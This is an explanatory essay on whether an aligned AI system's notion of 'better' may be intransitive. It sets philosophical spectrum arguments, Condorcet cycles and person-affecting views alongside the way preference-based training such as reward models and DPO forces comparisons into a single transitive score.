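# Should an Aligned AI System's Notion of "Better" Be Allowed to Be Intransitive?

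## What does it mean for "better" to be intransitive?

In ethics and decision theory, transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. "Taller than" follows the same pattern, but "beats" in rock, paper, scissors does not. Nearly all theories of value and of rational choice treat "better than" as transitive, and expected utility theory, on which game theory and much of modern economics rest, assumes it. But the philosophers Larry Temkin (from 1987) and Stuart Rachels (from 1993) have argued that "better than" may not be transitive, and that in a series of things, each better than the next, the last may even be better than the first.

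The dispute matters in practice for artificial intelligence. An AI system is aligned when it acts in accordance with what people intend, prefer and regard as permissible, and developers try to achieve this largely through comparisons. A person picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training then pushes the system towards the kind of answer that wins. If "better" can run in a circle, no answer in the circle is best, and somebody has to decide what the system should aim at instead.

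### Transitivity, acyclicity and completeness

The principle concerns what is better *all things considered*, meaning better after weighing every relevant consideration, rather than better in one respect. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) states it for all bearers of value, including outcomes, whole lives and single experiences.

Most of what follows uses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, described in Edward's short handout *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*. Thoma is looking for a place to rent and can afford any one of three apartments.

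| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 40 m² | a garden | 5 minutes |
| Lake | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| Brick | 100 m² | the brick wall next door | 30 minutes |

She prefers Lake to Garden because the extra space and lovely view outweigh the long commute. She prefers Brick to Lake because it is even larger and much closer to work. Transitivity requires her to prefer Brick to Garden. But she prefers Garden to Brick, because for her its better view and five-minute commute outweigh the lost space.

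Her preferences form a *cycle*, a chain in which she prefers each item to the next and the last to the first. A relation is *acyclic* if it contains no cycles. Transitivity guarantees acyclicity, assuming that nothing is both better and worse than the same thing. Suppose A is better than B, B than C, and C than A. By transitivity, the first two comparisons imply that A is better than C, which contradicts the third. In a longer cycle, applying transitivity repeatedly makes the first item better than the last, which leads to the same contradiction.

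Preferences can fail to be transitive without forming a circle. Suppose Thoma still prefers Lake to Garden and Brick to Lake, but rates Brick and Garden as equal or cannot rank them. Transitivity fails because it requires a preference for Brick over Garden, but there is no circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) retells a classic case involving 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker who dislikes sugar may rate each cup exactly as good as its neighbour, yet clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. "Equally good" is not transitive here, but there is no circle, because whenever the drinker prefers one cup to another, it is the one with less sugar.

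Nebel notes that a person can give up transitivity without accepting cycles. He calls people who accept cycles "cyclists", and he thinks they have the most powerful arguments against transitivity. The main ones are spectrum arguments, which build a cycle out of many small changes for the worse.

*Completeness* is a separate requirement from transitivity. A relation is complete if, for any two options, one is better than the other or they are exactly equal. People's preferences are often incomplete. For example, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. They need not think the two losses are equally bad. If they did, sparing one small pyramid should make the pandas' extinction the worse loss, but they may well still be unable to say which is worse. A *preferential gap* exists when neither option is preferred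 and the two are not equal. A ranking with such gaps can still be transitive. Thoma's preferences over the apartments, by contrast, are cyclic even though they are complete, since she has a view about every pair.

### Better, preferred, chosen

The apartment example is about one person's preferences. Which apartment is better is a separate question, and so is which one she ends up renting.

A claim that one outcome is better than another is about the outcomes and may be true whatever anyone thinks, whereas a preference always belongs to someone. If betterness is transitive, Thoma may be mistaken about at least one of the three pairs, much as a person can believe three things that cannot all be true. A choice is an act, and people have many preferences they can never act on, such as a preference for one lottery result over another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference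 by choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most economists have not gone that far, although some still hold that preferences are just patterns of choice.

A person's choices can be inconsistent even when the values behind them are not. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Erna, a polite dinner guest, declines the last apple in the bowl but takes the apple if there is also an orange. Inferring her taste in fruit from these choices would be a mistake. Edward describes a princess who must marry one of three princes and will be offered two of them. She decides to pick whichever of the two would win a boxing match. The records show that A has always beaten B, B has always beaten C, and C has always beaten A. Her choices will therefore follow a cycle, but it would be odd to conclude that each prince is better than the one he beats, or even that she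 likes him more.

Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, also distinguishes judging which outcomes are better from acting to bring about good ones. A rule such as "choose the best" usually links the two, where the best option is one at least as good as everything else on offer. This rule selects an option from every finite menu only if the underlying relation is complete and acyclic. A weaker rule, "choose something that nothing else beats", needs only acyclicity. Neither rule needs full transitivity, but both can fail when someone choosing from a single menu has cyclic preferences. If Thoma is offered all three apartments, for example, neither rule gives her an answer, because for each apartment there is another that she prefers.

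In much everyday reasoning, people assume without noticing that there are no cycles. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, describes a buyer choosing among seven car models. The buyer compares two, discards the loser, compares the winner with the next model, and reaches a decision after six comparisons. Discarding a loser is safe only if it would not have beaten a later model that beats the winner. Thoma's apartments show what happens otherwise. If she compares Garden with Lake and then the winner with Brick, she rents Brick. If she starts with Lake and Brick, she rents Garden, and if she starts with Garden and Brick, she rents Lake. The apartment she considers last always wins, so the estate agent who arranges the viewings in effect makes her decision.

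### Condorcet's paradox

Majority votes can also produce cycles when no voter has cyclic preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet found this in the eighteenth century while studying elections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* sets out the simplest version, in which three voters rank three candidates from best to worst. The right-hand columns show each voter's choice when only two candidates stand.

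| Voter | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| **Majority** | | **A, by 2 to 1** | **B, by 2 to 1** | **C, by 2 to 1** |

Each voter's ranking is complete and transitive, yet a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. There is therefore no *Condorcet winner*, a candidate who beats every rival one-on-one. Condorcet thought that a voting method should ignore individuals whose own preferences were circular.

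Thoma's apartments have the same structure as this table, with her three criteria in place of the voters. By size, the apartments rank Brick, Lake, Garden; by view, Lake, Garden, Brick; and by commute, Garden, Brick, Lake. In each of her three comparisons, she prefers the apartment that is better on two of the three criteria.

How far this excuses Thoma is debatable. Edward finds the group's cycle quite reasonable, since each member is consistent and the voting rule is fair. But a group need not have a single opinion about what is best, whereas a person choosing an apartment is trying to form one. Thoma also knows how large the differences are, for example that one commute is 55 minutes longer than another, while a ballot records only which candidate is ahead. If she fixed how much a square metre, a minute of travel and a good view were each worth to her, and added up the results, every apartment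 would get a total and no cycle could arise. Her preferences can be cyclic only if she does not weigh things this way, perhaps because what a consideration is worth depends on what she is comparing. Much of the disagreement between Temkin and his critics is about whether value itself could depend on the comparison.

### Training on comparisons

Developers of modern AI systems collect similar votes. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides into three stages. First, developers take a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text and train it further on examples of good answers. Second, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and use these records to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and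 returns one number. They usually fit the reward model with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, so that the answers people picked tend to score higher than the answers they rejected. Third, they adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved at the start of this stage.

People can compare only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model might give, so a reward model extends their verdicts to other answers by giving each answer a score. Because scores are numbers, the ranking they produce is always transitive. Suppose that three annotators rank three answers just as the voters in the table rank the candidates, so that the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To match all three verdicts, the reward model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible because A's score would have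 to be higher than itself. However much data or computing power is used, the scores will fail to match at least one of the majority's verdicts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a single scale of reward "forces the aggregate relation into a transitive ranking", and they point out that the problem can arise even when every annotator is consistent.

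If an answer counts as better only when its score leads by some margin, and that margin can differ for each pair, then scores can represent any acyclic relation on a finite set of options, including the intransitive ones. They still cannot represent a cycle, because the score would have to rise at every step and yet end where it started. Dropping the separate reward model does not remove this limit. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, treats the model's own probabilities as an implicit score, so, as Raheja and Pochhi explain, it keeps the assumption that each answer has a single value.

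### Where the question arises for an AI system

To ask whether an AI system's notion of "better" may be intransitive is therefore to ask about at least three different things.

The true standard of value is whatever makes one answer or action really better than another, all things considered. Temkin, Rachels and their opponents are arguing about this standard. Annotators' records alone cannot settle it, for the same reason that Thoma's preferences do not settle which apartment is better.

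"Better" can also refer to the training target, meaning the comparisons that developers collect and whatever they distil from them. These comparisons can be cyclic even when the true standard is not. Condorcet's paradox shows that pooling the judgments of people who honestly disagree can produce a cycle, even if each person is consistent. And if the true standard did contain cycles and annotators tracked it perfectly, an ordinary reward model would still remove the cycles before the language model learned from them, because it gives each response a single score.

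A trained system's choices can also be intransitive. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven language models choose repeatedly between pairs of items. In dilemmas about a runaway car, a model called GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Some philosophers hold that machines have no mental states and hence no preferences in the full sense. Chawla and colleagues take no stand on that and mean only that the model chooses as if it had preferences, and its choices form a cycle either way. Training with a single-score reward would not guarantee transitive choices, because the score belongs to the reward model, and the language model is a separate system that may learn it imperfectly.

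An answer for one of these levels needs further argument before it applies to the others. A developer who is certain that value is transitive still has to decide what to do with cyclic comparisons, and one who agrees with Temkin about value might still want a system that never chooses in circles.

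## Why do some philosophers think "better" can run in a circle?

Thoma's preferences about apartments run in a circle, but perhaps only because she has not thought hard enough about what a square metre is worth to her. Rachels and Temkin make the bolder claim that value itself can run in a circle. They describe outcomes that most people can compare two at a time with some confidence, yet the comparisons form a circle.

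### From agony to a hangnail

These philosophers rely mainly on the spectrum argument, which uses many small changes for the worse. Nebel gives a version that he credits to Rachels. It compares 26 equally long lives, A to Z. Apart from the pain listed below, each life is neither good nor bad, perhaps because the person is otherwise unconscious.

| Life | How long the pain lasts | How bad it is |
|---|---|---|
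| A | 1 year | excruciating agony |
| B | 2 years | slightly less intense than in A |
| C | 4 years | slightly less intense than in B |
| D | 8 years | slightly less intense than in C |
| … | doubling each time | slightly less intense each time |
| Y | 16,777,216 years | mild |
| Z | 33,554,432 years | slightly milder than in Y, like a hangnail |

A seems better than B, because the pain in B is only slightly milder but lasts a year longer. B seems better than C for the same reason, since another small drop in intensity doesn't make up for two more years of near-agony. The same reasoning applies to each pair down the table, through Y and Z. But A contains a year of the worst torture imaginable, while Z contains a very long-lasting hangnail, and to many people Z seems better than A.

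The same thing happens with pleasure, in reverse. Suppose a series of lives begins with a year of ecstasy, and each later life lasts twice as long as the one before but has slightly weaker pleasure. Each life seems better than the one before, yet many people would choose the year of ecstasy over 33 million years of mild pleasure.

Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, states the general claims behind the pain example:

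1. *The trade-off premise.* Any unpleasant experience, however intense and however long, is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
2. *The spectrum premise.* There is a range of distinguishable unpleasant experiences, from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
3. *The severity premise.* Extreme pain that lasts for a significant time is worse than very mild discomfort, however long the discomfort lasts.

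In Nebel's series, the trade-off premise yields 25 judgments, from "A is better than B" to "Y is better than Z". Transitivity, applied 24 times, implies that A is better than Z. But the severity premise implies that Z is better than A. Anyone who accepts all three premises must therefore give up transitivity.

The failure would also occur at a definite point in the series. A is better than B but not better than Z, so there must be a first life that A is not better than. The argument doesn't depend on knowing which life that is, but suppose it is M. Then A is better than L, and L is better than M, but A is not better than M.

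Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected in 2003 that the series might never get as far as the hangnail. They compared the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches the tortoise because he always has a smaller distance left to run. Suppose agony has an intensity of 100 and a hangnail 10, and the trade-off premise holds only for steps that close a tenth of the remaining gap. The intensities would run 100, 91, 82.9, 75.6 and so on, without ever reaching 10. The premise's wording allows this, but it is easy to fix. Carlson reads the premise as saying that one fixed step is small enough at every level of pain. If that step is half a point, the series reaches the hangnail in 180 steps. He also doubts that people can tell infinitely many intensities of pain apart, and if they cannot, the problem does not arise.

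Rachels devised the first spectrum argument against transitivity in a 1993 undergraduate thesis at Oxford. Temkin, whose 1987 article had prompted Rachels to think about the subject, says that the basic structure of his arguments still owes a great deal to Rachels's argument. Carlson traces roughly similar examples back to R. F. Harrod in 1936, although Harrod did not conclude that "better than" is intransitive. In the version that Rachels published in 1998, the duration grows a hundredfold at each step, and the final pain lasts 10⁵⁰ years. The numbers are absurdly large because someone who doubts that doubling the duration outweighs a slight drop in intensity may find it easier to agree when the pain lasts a hundred times as long.

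### Temkin's two questions

Temkin has spent years presenting the two controversial premises to audiences. He first asks people whether it would be better for them or someone they love to suffer a certain pain, or a slightly less intense pain that lasts two, three or five times as long. When he asked this at a lecture in 2012, all of the roughly forty people present chose the shorter, more intense pain.

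His other question is about two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of excruciating torture, after which a pill removes all memory of it and there are no lasting effects. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. At the lecture, all but one person preferred the life with the extra monthly bite, however long the lives might be.

Temkin estimates that well over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked prefer the extra mosquito bites to the two years of torture, and that over 95% also give the usual answer to his first question. If the same people answered both, more than 90% hold two views that together conflict with transitivity. The conflict appears if we start with the torture and repeatedly make the pain a little milder and much longer, until it amounts to one extra bite a month for most of a very long life.

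These are a lecturer's estimates from informal polls, but they do show that people other than the two philosophers share the premises. They are weaker evidence that people accept every step in the series. Temkin's first question doesn't specify the intensity or duration, and he considers it a strength that people answer without asking about them. But someone who answers with a headache in mind has not thought about each point between torture and an insect bite.

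Some people distrust any intuition about a life lasting millions of years. In his 2012 book, Temkin avoids such lives by spreading the harm across people instead. His example starts with ten people who are severely depressed, on average six days a week. That seems better than fifty people being slightly less depressed for five days a week, or a thousand people if fifty seems too few. If each further step adds more people and makes the depression milder, the series ends with an enormous population who each feel "pretty down once a month". Most people would think this last outcome better than the first.

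He defends the severity premise with further cases in which adding up small things seems the wrong way to judge. In one, many people could each get a single lick of a lollipop, but only if an innocent person suffered unbearable agony for years and then died slowly and alone. He thinks it would be better for them to go without, however many people would get a lick.

### Value that depends on the comparison

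Rachels (1998) argues that "better" can run in a circle because pains of very different intensity differ in kind. Each step in the series changes the pain only in degree, but enough steps turn one kind of pain into another. The rules for comparing pains of one kind need not apply across kinds.

Temkin offers a more general explanation, which starts from two views of what makes an outcome good. On the *internal aspects view*, how good an outcome is depends only on what the outcome itself is like. In principle, one could study it alone, weigh its happiness, equality, freedom and so on, and give it a score of, say, 1,013 units of goodness. The better of two outcomes would be the one with the higher score, so "better than" would be transitive, just as "is a higher number than" is.

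On the *essentially comparative view*, there may be no such score, or it may have no special significance. Which considerations matter, and how much, can depend on which options are being compared. One set of considerations may support A over B, and another may support B over C, while those that matter when comparing A with C favour C.

This fits the spectrum argument well. Suppose each step in the table cuts the intensity of the pain by a tenth. People seem to compare neighbouring lives by roughly multiplying intensity by duration. The total in B is 1.8 times the total in A, so A is better. If they compared A and Z in the same way, A would be far better, because the total in Z is about 2.4 million times as large. But most people instead ask which pain would ruin a life, and the pain in Z is only about 7% as intense as the pain in A.

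Some philosophers, including John Broome, think transitivity is part of what "better than" means, so no example could count against it. Temkin is happy to let them use the words that way, but he thinks there is another, more important sense. In this sense, A is better than B if, from an impartial perspective, there is most reason to rank A as more desirable, taking account of every factor relevant to *that comparison*. Whether the same factors are relevant to every comparison is then a question about value, which a definition cannot settle.

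Richard Kraut, reviewing Temkin's book, gives the example of a baseball league with three teams. A always beats B because of its pitching, B always beats C because of its batting, and C always beats A because it uses statistics to plan its strategy. Kraut thinks there is a lot to be said for calling the winner of each pair the better team, even though this produces a cycle. The boxing princes from the previous section have the same structure, and there the conclusion seemed silly. Baseball is a more favourable case for Kraut because the point of a baseball team is to win, whereas the princes were being compared as husbands. Even so, someone could reply that "usually beats" and "is better than" are different relations in baseball too.

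The essentially comparative view removes a reason to expect "better than" to be transitive, but it does not by itself produce a cycle. A cycle arises only if the relevant considerations change between comparisons in the right way, and the only evidence that they do comes from judgments about particular cases. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that the view gives "very limited support" to intransitivity.

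### Making people happy, or making happy people

Another argument for cycles starts from a popular idea about creating new people and doesn't need a long series of small steps. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the idea by saying that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz (2022) turns it into the principle that one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. If a person exists in only one of the two outcomes, neither outcome is better or worse for that person.

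Muñoz then describes three possible worlds. The numbers show how well each person's life goes, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | – |
| Betty | – | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | – | 20 |

Only Alan exists in both World 1 and World 2, and World 1 is better for him, so World 1 is better than World 2. Only Betty exists in both World 2 and World 3, and World 2 is better for her, so World 2 is better than World 3. Only Chico exists in both World 3 and World 1, and World 3 is better for him, so World 3 is better than World 1, which completes the circle. Each comparison depends on a different person, which is the kind of shift Temkin has in mind.

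Temkin's own example breaks transitivity without producing a circle. Ten billion people live at a welfare level of 1,000, and they can bring another ten billion into existence on a distant planet. Under one plan, the existing people rise to 1,100 and the newcomers live at 800. Under the other, the existing people drop to 800 and the same newcomers live at 1,100. On what he calls the *narrow person-affecting view*, the first plan is better than the status quo and the second is worse. By transitivity, the first plan should be better than the second. But if the choice is between the two plans, the same newcomers will exist either way and their interests count as much as everyone else's, so the plans are equally good.

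One response is to drop the person-affecting idea and add up the happiness in each outcome, whoever has it. To show what this leaves out, Temkin imagines God choosing between two worlds. In the first, everyone spends their first day in Hell and the rest of eternity in Heaven, but so many new people arrive each day that, from the second day on, Hell always holds twice as many people as Heaven. The second world is the same with Heaven and Hell swapped. On any given day the second world looks better, yet each person in it gets one day of Heaven followed by an eternity of Hell. Temkin thinks the first world is clearly better, and it is hard to disagree. If so, adding up the happiness at each moment is not enough, because it sometimes matters how things go for particular people over their whole lives.

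The example does not show that the person-affecting idea is right in general, and Temkin admits that it is implausible in many cases. One is Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem*, where a choice determines which people will exist. If a careless policy leads to the birth of people with mediocre lives, and a careful one would have led to different people with better lives, the careless policy is worse for nobody. Most people still think something is wrong with it. Temkin needs only the weaker claim that person-affecting considerations matter in some comparisons but not in others.

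### Fixed values that do not add up

Muñoz accepts that "better" might run in a circle but thinks Temkin has overlooked another way this could happen. The simple argument for transitivity assumes that the better of two things is the one with the higher value, that a thing's value stays the same whatever it is compared with, and that values can be ranked like numbers on a line. Temkin questions the second assumption. Muñoz shows that values can stay the same and still produce cycles if they can't be ranked that way.

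In Thoma's example, an apartment's size, view and commute don't depend on which other apartment she compares it with. Suppose that an apartment's value is just a list of three scores, one for each criterion, and that the better of two apartments is the one that scores higher on most criteria. Her cycle follows, even though no score changes and the criteria count equally in every comparison.

Majority rule is a poor way to combine values, though, because it ignores the size of the differences. Muñoz imagines rating philosophers for depth, elegance and funniness. Dina scores 10, 0 and 1, and Fumi scores 0, 1 and 2. By majority rule Fumi is better, because he is slightly more elegant and slightly funnier, even though Dina is far deeper. Muñoz calls such verdicts ridiculous and uses majority rule only to show that cycles are possible.

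Muñoz finds a more promising rule in Temkin's story about his own house. Temkin could install a fireplace in his den for $800, pay $1,100 for a double-sided one that would also heat his study, or do without. The double-sided fireplace seemed worth the extra $300, and a fireplace in the den seemed worth $800, but $1,100 seemed too much to spend on something he would seldom use. Temkin suggests that his options may really have formed a cycle. Muñoz can reproduce the cycle, keeping each option's cost and comfort fixed, with the simple rule that the cheaper option is better if the costs differ enough, and otherwise the more comfortable one is. Kraut's more ordinary explanation is that Temkin did not know how much he would enjoy each fireplace.

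The same kind of rule reproduces a spectrum argument. Muñoz describes 100 populations. The first has 10¹¹ people with a quality of life of 100. Each later population has ten times as many people as the one before, with a quality of life one point lower, so the last has 10¹¹⁰ people whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit's *Repugnant Conclusion* is that some population like the last would be better than one like the first. Muñoz gives each population two fixed scores, one for average quality of life and one for total well-being. If two populations' averages differ by 99 points or more, the one with the higher average is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher total is.

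Under this rule, each population is better than the one before it, yet the first is better than the last. Three of the 100 populations are enough to form a cycle, since population 100 is better than population 50, which is better than population 1, which is better than population 100. The cut-off is exact, so the cycle does not result from vagueness.

The exact cut-off is also hard to believe. Population 1 is better than population 100, but population 2 is worse than it, because the gap in quality is only 98 points. Muñoz admits that the rule is simplistic. A realistic version would need either a reason for putting the cut-off there or a more gradual change.

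This theory and Temkin's can give exactly the same rankings in the spectrum case, and some philosophers hold that theories of value with the same rankings are the same theory. Muñoz suspects that these philosophers are wrong. He argues that the huge amount of happiness in population 100 is a good thing about it whatever the alternative, so it should remain part of that population's value even when the gap in quality decides the comparison. Persson, in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, also argues that the internal aspects view can lead to intransitivity, but for different reasons. Temkin replied that Persson's arguments had not persuaded him.

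Whoever is right about that, Muñoz makes transitivity harder to defend. Its defenders have to show both that an outcome's value is the same in every comparison and that its different kinds of value combine into something like a single number. Using a reward model's single score assumes both.

### How far the problem spreads

Alex Friedman argues in his 2009 article *Intransitive Ethics* that the problem extends well beyond cases about torture and imaginary populations. He claims that any ethical theory complex enough to be even minimally plausible leads to intransitive preferences. Even act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, avoids them only in its least plausible version. Friedman calls this a "foundational crisis in ethics".

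A utilitarian can escape the spectrum argument by multiplying the intensity of each pain by its duration and comparing the totals, but must then accept that enough extra mosquito bites would be worse than two years of torture. Temkin finds this position "admirably consistent" but thinks few people are willing to accept it.

How alarming Friedman's claim is depends on what counts as intransitive. He connects it with a debate about whether numbers matter morally, where John Taurek is the best-known sceptic. Muñoz (2022) gives an example in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*. You have one dose of a drug. Aaron and Alex need half a dose each to survive, and Betty needs all of it. On Taurek's view, saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron alone and wasting the other half, because it is better for Alex and worse for nobody. But saving Betty is neither better nor worse than either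 of these options. If "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", then "equally good" is not transitive.

There is no circle here, however, and "better than" itself remains transitive. Muñoz gives a similar example with drinks. Coffee and tea may be equally appealing, and coffee at a slightly nicer temperature is better than the original coffee, but the improved coffee need not be better than the tea. If failures this mild count, it is easy to believe that every plausible theory has some, but it would take much more to show that every plausible theory contains cycles.

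Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, describes a cycle that doesn't depend on any ethical theory. He imagines a man attached to a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each setting hurts slightly more than the last, but the man cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, and he receives $10,000 every time he moves up. As White (2017) explains, the man prefers each setting to the one below it because he feels no worse and is $10,000 richer. By setting 1,000, he is in so much pain that he would give back all $10 million to turn the device off.

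The case is like the 1,000 cups of coffee in the previous section, with money added. If the drinker earned a cent for each extra grain of sugar, she would have a reason to prefer each cup to the one before. If she would still rather have the first cup than the last cup plus $9.99, her preferences form a cycle.

Quinn's example is easier to imagine than a hangnail that lasts for 33 million years, and each of the man's preferences makes sense. But those preferences could be reasonable even if value itself is transitive. The example also depends on differences too small to feel, while in Rachels's and Temkin's arguments a person can tell each pain from the next.

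### What Temkin now claims

For many years Temkin argued that examples like these show that "better than" is not transitive. He now thinks this was too strong, and says that he has a series of *impossibility arguments*. Each shows that several attractive principles cannot all be true, but not which of them is false.

In the spectrum argument, transitivity is one of the principles. The others are more careful versions of the trade-off and severity premises, which Temkin calls the First and Second Standard Views:

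- In general, more intense suffering for a shorter time is better than less intense suffering for a longer time, if the difference in intensity is small enough and the difference in duration is large enough.
- In general, a more intense pain of significant duration is worse than a much milder pain of almost any duration, if the more intense pain would seriously damage a person's life and the milder one would not.

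Temkin believes that giving up any of the three would have deeply implausible implications. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who decides to drop one, cannot bear to lose it, and lunges to save it but lets go of another.

It is therefore possible to accept everything Temkin claims to have shown and still believe that "better than" is transitive. Kagan (2015), in *The Costs of Transitivity*, agrees that the principles are incompatible but is mostly inclined to keep transitivity. Kraut leans the other way. He notes that the two Standard Views are modest claims that certain trade-offs are sometimes desirable or undesirable, with numbers you can choose yourself. The claim that "better than" must be transitive, as a matter of logic or meaning, allows no exceptions, and he finds it the most open to doubt of the three. This means only that we would need an argument for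 transitivity, not that transitivity fails.

Temkin mentions another way to keep transitivity. If the relevant considerations change from one comparison to the next, "better than" may not stand for a single relation throughout the series, so transitivity would not apply to these cases. But he thinks this would cause much the same practical difficulties as giving transitivity up. The buyer choosing among seven cars, for instance, still could not safely rule out a car that lost a comparison.

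## Is it more reasonable to reject the judgements that produce the circle?

Many of Temkin's critics agree that his examples conflict with transitivity, but they would rather give up one of the judgements in the circle. In the series of lives from A, which contains a year of agony, to Z, which contains a hangnail that lasts a very long time, this usually means rejecting either the trade-off premise, which implies that each life is worse than the one before it, or the severity premise, which implies that A is worse than Z.

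Some critics argue only that "better" cannot run in a circle, and leave open which judgement is mistaken. Others try to find the mistake and to explain why so many people make it.

### Is transitivity part of the meaning of "better"?

John Broome and Michael Huemer think that "better than" is transitive because of what the words mean. Huemer argues that to call A better than B is to say that A has a higher degree of goodness, and that how good a thing is depends on that thing alone, not on what we compare it with. If he is right on both points, there cannot be a circle of things each better than the next, just as there cannot be a circle of people each taller than the next.

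Anyone who holds Temkin's essentially comparative view will reject the second premise, so the argument will not persuade them. The grammar of comparatives doesn't guarantee transitivity either. Handfield, who defends transitivity, invents the word "ertnog" to show this. One object is more ertnog than another if it is at least two inches taller or, when their heights are closer than that, if it is heavier. Suppose A is 70 inches tall and weighs 180 pounds, B is 71 inches and 170 pounds, and C is 72 inches and 160 pounds. A is more ertnog than B, and B is more ertnog than C, because the first is heavier each time. But C is more ertnog than A, because it is two inches taller. The definition is clear and uses only the objects' own heights and weights, yet it produces a circle.

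Broome could reply that "more ertnog" isn't a real comparative, because no object has a degree of ertnogness. But then we need to know whether the relation that should guide our choices is a real comparative, and we can't learn that from the meaning of a word. So Temkin is willing to concede the word "better" to Broome. But Nebel thinks that cyclists who reject the usual accounts of comparatives need to give another, because the spectrum arguments use the words "better than" and we otherwise don't know what their premises mean.

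We can accept the argument from meaning without giving up any particular judgement, but for the same reason it doesn't help much. Even if it works, it shows only that the trade-off premise or the severity premise is false in some case, not which premise is false or in which case.

### Counting the options more finely

"Better" might still be transitive even if Temkin is right that an outcome's value depends on what it is compared with. In *Vaulting Intuition*, Voorhoeve (2013) describes a choice between curing one young person of a fatal illness, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, and saving several billion people from a very slight one. Suppose we should help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000. But we should help the one rather than the billions, because a very slight impairment is irrelevant when someone's life is at stake.

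Voorhoeve thinks this apparent circle contains four options, not three, because curing a slight impairment when nobody's life is at stake is different from curing it while leaving someone to die. If we count these separately, curing the impairment ranks highest when no life is at stake and lowest when it means leaving someone to die, with the 10,000 and the one young person in between. When all three groups need help, we should help the 10,000.

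Temkin objects, as he did with the car buyer, that we can no longer carry the result of one comparison over to a new choice. Voorhoeve admits that this is inconvenient, but he thinks transitivity matters mainly because it guarantees that at least one of the available options is no worse than any other, and his ranking still guarantees that. Handfield agrees, and adds that Temkin's demand creates a problem of its own. If "better" must stay transitive when the available options change, then presumably the ranking of two options should also never reverse when they change. But on Temkin's view, A could be better than B when they are the only two options and worse than B when a third is available.

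Redescribing the options lets us keep both premises, but it can be too easy. Thoma could escape her circle by insisting that Garden-when-I-could-have-Brick is a different apartment from Garden-when-I-could-have-Lake. Voorhoeve therefore allows a distinction only when the moral view being considered treats it as a reason for choosing differently. Leaving someone to die clearly qualifies. Such a difference is much harder to find in the series of pains, and Voorhoeve doesn't try to find one. He argues instead that our intuitions about the series are unreliable.

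### A worse life that is not bad

Nebel combines the series of pains with a series of pleasures running the other way to argue that anyone who accepts the circle is committed to something even stranger.

| Life | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,663,296 years, mild | 1 year, agony |
| B | 50,331,648 years, slightly more intense | 2 years, slightly less intense |
| … | half as long each time, slightly more intense | twice as long each time, slightly less intense |
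| Y | 6 years, close to ecstasy | 16,777,216 years, mild |
| Z | 3 years, ecstasy | 33,554,432 years, slightly milder |

Each life has half as much time in pleasure as the one before and twice as much in pain, with only slight changes in intensity to make up for it. So each life seems much worse than the one before. But a cyclist thinks agony is worse than any amount of mild pain, and ecstasy is better than any amount of mild pleasure. By those standards A is a bad life and Z is a good one, so Z is better than A.

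Nebel then uses the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad, which he calls the *badness principle*. A is bad and B is worse than A, so B is bad. C is worse than B, so C is bad. After 25 steps, it follows that Z is bad, although Z is supposed to be good. The argument never uses transitivity, because it compares only neighbouring lives.

To avoid this result, a cyclist who accepts all the comparisons has to say that some life in the series is bad and that the next one, though worse, is not bad. A matching *goodness principle*, that anything better than a good thing is also good, causes a similar problem, because the cyclist has to say that some good life is worse than a life that is not good. These problems take away the hope that, even if "better" runs in a circle, we could still sort outcomes into good and bad and always choose a good one over a bad one.

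Temkin rejects the general rule behind the two principles, that anything taller than a tall thing is tall, anything richer than a rich thing is rich, and so on. He accepts it for "tall" but not for "hairy". He imagines a head with an even covering of hair and a long series of changes, each of which adds many hairs but spreads them slightly less evenly. Each change seems to make the head hairier, but the last head has a bald patch six inches across. Temkin thinks that a tiny change in the pattern can determine whether a head is hairy, even though it can't determine which of two heads is hairier.

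Nebel finds this very hard to believe. If the extra hair is enough to make a head hairier despite the patchier pattern, it should also count towards whether the head is hairy. The example is itself a spectrum argument, so it gives little independent support to the others.

Nebel also argues from Temkin's own account of "better", on which the better outcome is the one we have most reason to prefer. If the goodness principle were false, we could have good reason to want outcome A and good reason to prefer B to A, but no good reason to want B. Nebel doubts that anyone could even want A and prefer B to A without wanting B.

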